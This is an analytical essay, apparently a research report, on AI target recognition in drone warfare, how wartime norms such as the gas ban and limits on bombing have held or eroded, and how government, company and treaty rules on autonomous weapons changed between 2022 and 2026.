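States can buy all the parts for AI guidance, but not experience with it. Their armed forces also have to test weapons, train people and get legal approval, which takes time that Ukraine does not have.

Groups with state sponsors have usually been the first to adopt drones. *On the Horizon*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, credits Hezbollah and Hamas with pioneering drones among armed groups because they had more resources and technical knowledge. It is unclear how much outside help Hezbollah needed for its new drones. The Middle East Institute's *Russia’s Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) reports that Russia gave Iran fibre-optic drone components and that Iran passed the technology to its proxies. Stracquadanio's sources describe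 drones that Hezbollah appears to build locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics. Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, says the group is teaching itself to use FPV drones, though he thinks Iran may have had Russian training. Both accounts could be true if the fibre-optic technology came from abroad and the rest from workshops in Lebanon.

A sponsor may also hold back its best software. Germany kept good radar from Japan partly because it feared the Allies would capture it. Russia or Iran would run the same risk by giving AI-guided drones to a group fighting Israel, since Israeli troops could recover the drones the group lost.

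Armed groups without state sponsors are further behind. In the attacks that Lawfare describes, ISWAP used four drones modified to carry improvised grenades. JNIM is the only armed group in Africa to have attacked with drones in three countries, but there is no sign that it uses recognition software. Colombian guerrillas tried to use a fibre-optic drone against an army helicopter but failed, according to Grey Dynamics' *Multi-Domain Drone Warfare*. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) judges that militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan have been slower still to adopt new technology. These groups also mostly fight armies that jam them less than Russia and Ukraine jam each other, so they have less need of AI guidance.

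### Has anyone else used AI guidance in combat?

On a loose definition of AI guidance, states other than Russia and Ukraine have had it for decades. The American Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since the 1990s, locks on to an infrared image of its target and steers itself. It is harder to establish whether anyone besides Russia and Ukraine has attacked with a drone that uses AI to recognise or follow its target.

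The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys, and that users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

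The panel did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 acting alone had killed anyone. STM had advertised the drone's autonomous features. After the report became famous, STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

The evidence shows that a capable weapon was in Libya, and makes it plausible that someone used terminal guidance there in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It doesn't show that a machine chose people to attack, because a weapon that attacks without a data link may be using only terminal guidance.

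Israel may be another example. Press reports said that in May 2021 it used a swarm of small drones that worked together to find Hamas fighters in Gaza. Public accounts don't make clear how much the operators decided.

The strongest recent case is the US launch of LUCAS attack drones at Iran on February 28, reported in Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). Central Command calls the drones autonomous. The Washington Times reports that AI lets a LUCAS complete its route despite jamming and that the drone can strike without human oversight. When senators asked Major General Steve Marks, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, what the AI does, he said he could answer only in a classified setting.

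Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who helped write Directive 3000.09, says that LUCAS is not an autonomous weapon, although parts of its flight are autonomous. She compares its publicly known features to protection against jamming. By her description, the software provides navigation to a place that people chose beforehand, not terminal guidance. The United States has therefore probably used AI to navigate attack drones in combat, but whether those drones also recognised targets remains secret.

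As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of AI target recognition or tracking on an attack drone outside the Russia–Ukraine war, and no credible report of an armed group using it. However, the American and Libyan cases make it more likely than not that a state other than Russia and Ukraine has already used it.

### Why attribution is hard

An attack by a drone that chose its own target can look the same from the ground as an attack by one that a pilot steered. Radio silence doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because a basic Shahed flying to fixed coordinates may transmit nothing, and a fibre-optic drone communicates through its cable.

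Wreckage is better evidence, but it is often ambiguous. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia computers the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. A computer shows what a drone could do, but only its stored software and logs can show what the drone did on a given flight. An explosion usually destroys both. The conflict databases that count drone strikes don't record how each drone found its target.

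Sources on AI guidance have their own interests. Manufacturers advertise autonomy to customers and play it down when someone alleges a war crime. Attacking armies keep their software secret. Armed groups publish videos to impress supporters, and a box drawn around a target on screen is weak evidence of AI guidance, because ordinary camera software draws the same box.

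## How war has loosened or preserved restraint

Limits on other weapons have much longer records than any limit on military AI. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that in the twentieth century states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, while limits on targeting civilians generally failed. The same armies produced both results, sometimes in the same war, so being at war can't by itself explain whether a limit holds.

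### How a limit gives way

Governments seldom declare a rule void and are more likely to plead necessity for breaking it. Iraq did so over its use of gas against Iran in the 1980s, which it admitted only in the last year of the war. Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that even then Iraq's leaders endorsed the general ban and claimed only a right to defend their territory.

Both sides in a war can break a rule in retaliation while each blames the other. They can also reinterpret whom or what the rule covers. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, for example, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

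Commanders can also widen the list of targets in small steps. In September 1939 a German naval staff officer proposed "silent approval" for sinking darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed, provided that submarine captains logged the victims as mistaken for warships. Admirals later testified that the navy never forwarded such an order.

Restraint can also weaken as people get used to violations. The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm starts to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them, and that it has disappeared once people stop describing the new practice as a violation. Richard Price, who wrote the standard history of the ban on chemical weapons, says in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that the public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

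Open argument about a rule is a less reliable sign that it is weakening. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) separate disputes over how to apply a norm from disputes over whether it should exist. Disputes over application are normal, since no drafter foresees every case, and they often make a norm clearer. If a government tortures prisoners but defends this as an exception, and other governments condemn it, the ban on torture may even become stronger. A norm weakens when challengers persistently attack its basic claim. Their example is the ban on commercial whaling, where the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that the power of the challengers mattered in their historical cases, while in recent ones the shift came from a belief that international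 institutions were unfair.

A norm's wording also affects whether it survives a challenge. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) compared six norms that had been successfully challenged. They found that a precise norm dies when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and conditions are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in stable conditions survives with a narrower scope. They studied only successful challenges, so their cases can't show how often challenges fail.

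Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that even the norms said to have died did not. They re-examined the norms against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states declare war, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them. Scholars disagree partly because they measure norms differently. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that they judge a norm by its legal status, by compliance or by whether states speak in its favour, and so reach competing conclusions. Compliance with a norm can be poor for years while nearly every government still professes it.

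### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments singled out three practices as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. Britain and Germany entered the war in 1939 wanting to avoid all three, at least against each other.

| | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Bombing of cities | Poison gas |
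|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in 1939 | Treaty rules of 1930, reaffirmed in 1936 | No treaty; an understanding reached at the start of the war | Geneva Protocol of 1925, with fresh pledges |
| Early breach | German submarine sinks the liner Athenia, September 3, 1939 | British raid on Mönchengladbach, May 11–12, 1940 | Polish mustard gas injures and kills German soldiers, September 1939 |
| Response | Britain calls it deliberate and takes countermeasures | Germany does not retaliate | Germany assumes that nobody in command ordered it |
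| Outcome | Germany largely unrestricted against Britain by October 1939; Britain follows in spring 1940 | Both sides bomb cities from autumn 1940 | Neither uses gas deliberately against the other in battle |

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Legro (1994) explains why some limits held and others broke down by military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers treat an accident as proof of enemy intent and press for escalation when the forbidden practice suits those beliefs, and play the accident down when it does not.

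The submarine case fits well at first. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States. The captain who sank the Athenia, killing 112 people, claimed that she was zigzagging without lights, but both claims were false and the evening was clear. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping and miss no opportunity, and they received instructions on the legal procedures only on the eve of war. When the news arrived, Dönitz was the only German leader to suspect one of his own men.

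The Royal Navy saw submarines as weapons against warships. Its first submarine attack of the Second World War was an accidental one on another British submarine. In December 1939 the submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen at 2,000 yards. The Salmon's captain believed that international law forbade him to fire without warning, so he surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft drove him off. According to Legro, the Bremen was carrying troops at the time, and the captain could lawfully have sunk it.

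The American navy is harder for Legro's theory to explain. He notes that it had neglected the submarine between the wars, much as the British had. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Culture may explain who broke the limit first, but not why a navy with different habits abandoned it in a day. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but did not count this in his sentence because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

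Britain moved first in the air war. Its bombers may have hit Mönchengladbach by mistake, but on May 15, 1940, the government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Hitler reportedly blamed the first raids on someone losing his head. On August 24, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London, killing four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry. The next day, Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin.

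Legro attributes the opposite reactions to differences between the two air forces. The RAF had taught since the First World War that bombing would break an enemy's morale, while the German air force had built itself mainly to support armies. Churchill had doubted the RAF's theory before he became prime minister, but adopted it once the RAF was advising him and had little else to offer against Germany. Some historians suspect that he instead wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's hard-pressed airfields. Legro replies that little direct evidence supports this and that the fighter force was not yet in its worst trouble. But Churchill had already asked in July for a plan to bomb Berlin, to be ready by September 1, so the London raid may have been more an opportunity to carry out the bombing than the cause of it.

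German restraint was also limited. Historians still disagree about whether the earlier raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam were lawful attacks on defended cities or terror bombing, and from September 1940 Germany bombed London night after night. The German air force had not been designed to bomb cities, but it took only two weeks to switch to them.

Gas incidents were at least as provocative, and both sides kept them quiet. When the German foreign ministry wanted to use the Polish gas attack for propaganda, General Franz Halder stopped it, apparently because he feared it would start a gas war. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Some 1,000 people died in the raid and its aftermath, many of them from the gas, and the Allies censored the medical reports. Near the end of the war Germany gave chemical stocks priority on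 its scarce transport so that the enemy would have no pretext for using gas. This restraint held only on the battlefield among the European powers and the United States. Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered millions of people with it in its extermination camps.

Fear of retaliation explains part of this. In 1942 British commanders chose to ignore Japan's use of gas because they thought India was vulnerable to it. Fear can keep a weapon out of use even without a norm against it, as it did with the foil strips called Window. But fear did not protect cities, even though both sides could bomb them. The United States also used flamethrowers rather than gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been effective and Japan could not have answered in kind.

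Price starts from that puzzle. Price and Tannenwald argue that people had come to see gas as a different kind of weapon, so any use of it, however small, violated the norm against it. They add that armies were unprepared for gas partly because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. On this view, the military culture that Legro treats as a cause was partly a result of the norm.

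Legro's evidence only partly supports them. British officers disliked gas because it brought civilian chemists into their work and complicated the battlefield, and German officers disliked it because it slowed an advance. Their objections were more professional than moral. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff opposed gas mainly because it would take the place of high explosive in the bombers.

No single explanation accounts for all three cases. In 1939 stigma and the fear of reprisal applied to all of them, but only gas lacked powerful officers who wanted to use it. This seems to be the most important difference, though the stigma against gas had helped discourage such support.

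### How a war produced the ban on gas

War had also created the modern rule against gas weapons. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon that did not yet exist. Delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban on shells did not strictly cover, and defended using gas as no crueller than tearing men apart with artillery. Both sides then used gas until the end of the First World War.

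Price and Tannenwald think the rule survived such widespread violation largely by accident. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and gas-warfare departments that wanted funding exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, and their opponents repeated the exaggerations. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban, although his expert subcommittee had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but diplomats copied the clause into the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The clause was easier to accept because they could present it as a restatement of the old rule.

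The return to a ban after the First World War thus drew on both the horror of the war and the text of the prewar ban. Violations can also contribute to stronger rules in other ways. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Lesch (2023) argues that this happened with the ban on torture, and he traces the change to how international institutions handle violations.

Later users of gas mostly denied using it. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the large attack in Syria that year had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators agreed, although the threatened Western military strikes did not follow and prosecutions looked unlikely. That judgment was somewhat generous, since attacks in Syria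 continued. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* also notes that someone has used such weapons in almost every decade since their invention. Compliance fell in some wars, but no government has used those attacks to argue that gas should be an ordinary weapon.

### Targeted killing after 2001

In 1976 President Gerald Ford forbade US government employees to engage in political assassination. His successors kept the ban, but none defined assassination. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned its open policy of killing Palestinian militants. On November 3, 2002, a CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda leader and five others in a car in Yemen, far from the war in Afghanistan. Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called the strike a summary execution, but few other governments objected in public.

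American officials argued that the assassination ban did not apply because the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and was also defending itself, and killing an enemy fighter is not assassination. Officials then broadened the terms of this argument. The Justice Department said in a paper that became public in 2013 that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Targets widened from named leaders to men whom analysts judged suspicious by their behaviour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama. Since September 2025 the United States has also attacked boats that it says carry drugs, arguing that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels.

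Other states took up the practice and the arguments separately.

| State | Practice | Public justification |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria with a drone in August 2015 | Self-defence, reported to the UN Security Council |
| Turkey | Drone strikes on Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria | Self-defence; it told the Council in 2015 that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop threats from its territory |
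| Australia, Canada | Joined the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria in 2015, without a comparable programme of their own | Self-defence, on the ground that Syria was unwilling or unable to act |
| Pakistan | Drone strikes on militants inside its own borders from 2015 | No claim to strike abroad was needed |
| Russia | A German court found that it had ordered the killing of a Chechen exile in Berlin in 2019 | Denied any part in it |

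Russia's denial does not change the rule against killing exiles. Western governments and Turkey did more to change the law with their letters, because they claimed a general right based on their reading of self-defence. Mexico and Brazil have objected to that reading, so the question is not settled.

Scholars dispute how much of this the United States caused. Andris Banka and Adam Quinn argue in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) that by leaking details of strikes without formally admitting them, American officials let people get used to the practice before anyone had to defend it. But Israel had adopted its policy openly in 2000, and Turkey had bombed Kurdish fighters in Iraq for decades before it had armed drones, so it would probably have used drones there whatever the United States did. American practice more plausibly affected what governments were willing to say in public.

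Another dispute is about which norm weakened. The rule against killing foreign officials seemed safer than any protection for suspected terrorists until January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq and again claimed self-defence. The UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, Agnès Callamard, judged the strike unlawful. Both norms were vague, and so far both have changed in the way Panke and Petersohn describe for vague rules, keeping their wording but covering fewer cases.

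### Leaving the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 left its members much less room for reinterpretation. It forbids them to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, and it allows no reservations. Russia, the United States and China never joined. Russian forces have laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine since 2022. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukraine, a member, had also used banned mines in 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

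On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had risen significantly and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland followed on April 1. Its defence chief had already raised the idea in late 2024, citing Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine.

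| State | Vote in parliament | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 16, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 8, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | June 4, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | June 19, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | June 25, 2025 (lower house) | February 20, 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it declared the convention suspended instead. Several members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension.

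The five governments broke no rule, since they gave notice and promised to keep protecting civilians. But their withdrawals are stronger evidence of erosion than most violations are, because governments that had accepted a total ban said openly that they no longer wanted it. The withdrawals also match Panke and Petersohn's prediction for a precise norm in changing conditions.

It is less clear that combat use caused the withdrawals. Mines had slowed Ukraine's 2023 offensive, which demonstrated their value, but Russia's invasion would have frightened its neighbours even if neither army had laid mines. Norway also borders Russia and watched the same war, yet it stayed in the convention, arguing that departures would weaken the stigma on mines everywhere. But its border with Russia is short and remote, and it hosted the negotiations that produced the convention. About 160 states remain members,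 and most face no comparable threat.

### When combat use erodes a norm

Combat use alone seldom erodes a norm. Gas attacks in Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria were deadly and mostly went unpunished, yet governments still deny such attacks. A norm is likely to erode when a service has already built its plans around the forbidden practice, as the RAF had with bombing. The American submarine campaign suggests that a pressing enough need can erode a norm even without such plans.

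Restraint is also more likely to loosen when a powerful state defends its conduct as lawful and other states adopt the defence. Silence from uninvolved states contributes, as it did after the strike in Yemen. An enemy not bound by the rule adds pressure to loosen it, but Norway's decision shows that governments can resist that pressure.

Norms last longer when breaches are easy to see. A shell either contains gas or it doesn't, while bombing can expand gradually from a factory inside a city to the city itself. Visibility doesn't guarantee that a norm will survive, since the sinking of the passenger liner Athenia was an obvious breach, but it makes gradual erosion harder.

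A few famous cases can't show how often wars destroy norms, but they suggest that limits on autonomous weapons are more like those on bombing than those on gas. Armies at war want the weapons, outsiders can rarely see a breach, and the standards for human control are vague enough to allow looser readings. If the limits weaken, it will probably be through such readings, with governments still claiming human control while humans control fewer of the decisions in an attack.

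## Rules on AI weapons since 2022

Armies' habits, national policy, the terms companies set for their customers, and international law can all limit the military use of AI. The wars since 2022 have changed armies' habits far more than they have changed the official wording on human control. Companies have made the clearest reversals of written limits.

### What governments say about human approval

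Before 2022, a person chose the target in almost every drone strike. The weapons that could choose their own targets were mainly missile defences and a few radar-hunting drones such as the Harpy. By December 2026, Russia and Ukraine were both regularly using terminal guidance, and both had probably tried drones that choose their own targets. Official positions on AI weapons have changed much less over the same period.

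| Government | Before 2022 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | No published definition of an autonomous weapon | A commander says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems |
| Russia | Accepts human control in principle, but leaves its form to each state | Says existing law is enough and opposes treaty negotiations |
| Israel | Says human judgment is always part of the process | Says analysts examine each target independently |
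| United States | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Same requirement, but the president has ordered an update |

Ukraine never promised to keep a person involved in every attack. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation and later defence minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

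Israel's statement in reply to the reports about its Lavender system would be literally true even if an officer spent 20 seconds on each name, as some officers said they did. Officials who promise human approval rarely say how long a check should take or what the person must look at. An army can therefore keep the promise while giving each approval less attention.

Even well-informed observers struggle to describe current practice consistently. CSIS states in its paper on defining autonomy that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from launch to strike, though Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. It later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may rest on different thresholds, but together they leave unclear whether, and when, Russia began fielding such systems.

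### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2026

The United States has published more about its policy than the other three, so changes there are easier to follow. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its stated aim was to reduce the risk of unintended attacks caused by human error, faulty software or enemy hacking.

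The directive required a demanding review by senior officials and exempted some systems, such as cyber weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Some Pentagon leaders nevertheless saw the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, according to Lawfare, and for ten years this misreading may have restrained the Pentagon more than the policy itself did.

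The Pentagon revised the directive on January 25, 2023, eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Lawfare attributes the timing to the directive's ten-year term, which had run out at the end of 2022. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who developed the theory of adoption capacity, was then running the Pentagon office in charge of the revision and called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new text took account of advances in AI, set up a senior oversight group and clarified which offices were responsible for what. It also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the meaning stayed the same because the directive defines an operator as a person.

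Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against such weapons, called the revision inadequate but agreed that it did not radically change the policy. The official and Human Rights Watch had opposite reasons to exaggerate, so their agreement is good evidence that American policy changed little in the first year of the war in Ukraine.

U.S. policy began to change in 2026. On January 9 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reads the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. On June 5 President Donald Trump signed the memorandum ordering an update of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must now review every year.

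The memorandum requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, and it holds commanders responsible for how they use them. It does not tell the Pentagon to weaken the rule on human judgment, but it uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a complaint about rival countries. The memorandum also canceled President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy, partly classified, without specifying whether it should contain such a list.

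In June, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a hurried rewrite cut testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). There was no sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on June 10, would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, define much of what it means. Liang reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it would assign realistic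 testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not settled the question by October 22, when the Center for American Progress was still urging it to include strong limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

If the Senate's language becomes law, the argument about loosening the rule will have made it more precise. But spending is adding pressure to loosen it. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and autonomous systems, had a budget of $225 million after its creation in late 2025, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. Much of that money would buy drones with human pilots. Still, Vincent reports that at the end of November the leaders of Project Agincourt set near-term deadlines for establishing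 the Autonomous Warfare Command. Britain's experience with bombers in 1940 suggests that restraint is hardest to keep once a service has organised itself around a weapon.

### What companies promised and what they sell

Companies had no well-known rules on military AI until 2018, when Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into today's targeting software. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect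 for international law but no longer rules out weapons.

In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its usage policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses with a narrower ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people.

Anthropic was then the only AI company cleared for classified American networks. Its contract terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop both exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power them, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve the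 models' reliability.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted Anthropic to permit use for all lawful purposes. The two sides' stated positions on autonomous weapons were close, and they disagreed mainly over who would decide whether a use was acceptable.

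On February 27 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and gave itself six months to remove the company's models. CIGI cites reports by The Wall Street Journal and Axios that hours later American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. It announced that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds much like Anthropic's limit, but the contract language it published is weaker. The contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but does not forbid autonomous weapons.

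OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so a looser directive would not loosen the agreement. It also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, not on devices at the front. Its national security chief, quoted by CIGI, argued that autonomous weapons need software that runs on the weapon itself, so a cloud-only model cannot be part of one.

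A cloud-only rule is a barrier for a drone that has to finish its attack after jamming cuts its link. It restricts decision support much less, because that software runs on servers behind the front. Claude reportedly provided such support in Iran, proposing and ranking targets within Maven, and a cloud-only rule would not prevent this use.

The June memorandum then required the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without official approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this requirement to the dispute with Anthropic. A company can still refuse to sign a contract, though the Pentagon showed in February that refusing may have consequences.

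Of the four kinds of limit, company rules have most clearly weakened. Google's pledge was precise and public, and the company withdrew it after almost seven years rather than claiming an exception to it. But few companies made such a pledge, and traditional arms manufacturers never did.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons informally in 2014 and through a group of governmental experts from 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, one of which says that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. At the review conference of December 2021, military powers including Russia and the United States blocked the start of treaty negotiations.

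They could do so because the convention works by consensus, which means any one member can block a proposal that all the others support.

The next review conference, in November 2026, went much the same way. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist. Being open to talks is a weaker commitment than wanting a ban or being ready to sign one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs the technology and raised procedural objections.

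*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over one week. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the account of the drafts is specific. A clear majority supported the plan at the start of the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite define, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

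At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Delegates said privately that the Russian team had no authority from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus, and the members will decide its legal status at the end. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the previous mandate told the experts only to consider and formulate "elements of an instrument". Opponents of negotiations proposed returning to "consider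 and formulate" during the week, but did not succeed. However, any state will still be able to veto a binding protocol in 2028.

### Votes at the UN and public opinion

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show divisions that a consensus rule hides. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, after its disarmament committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The committee's vote the next year was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and its vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

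The fall in yes votes between 2023 and 2025 means little, because eight fewer states voted. The changes in position by the United States, from yes to no, and Israel, from abstaining to no, matter more. Russia voted no every time.

Voluntary declarations have also lost support among major powers. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed guidelines at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and CIGI lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused.

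Public opinion seems to roughly match campaigners' position on only one kind of weapon, systems that attack without human intervention. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six uses of AI were, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell as uses became more lethal and more automated. The defence system had the least support in every country, even though the question made it sound fairly acceptable by describing it as a defence that attacks only enemy units.

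People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of military AI overall, followed by those with hawkish views. Moral opposition to machines that kill was linked mainly to views of the fully autonomous system and only weakly to views of the other uses. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed military AI for protection.

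The 2026 survey alone can't show whether opinion has softened since 2022. An Ipsos poll that campaigners commissioned in December 2020 found 62 percent of people in 28 countries opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, but its question and set of countries were different. The 2026 survey also left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, where combat use might have changed opinion most, and it came before the American campaign in Iran. If the public accepts most military uses and objects to one, governments can expect little pressure over software that proposes targets as long as a person approves each strike.

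### What else could have caused the changes

Battlefield need, above all the need to get past jamming, best explains what the Russian and Ukrainian armies do. It explains American policy less well, because the war in Ukraine was under way during both recent administrations, whose policies differed.

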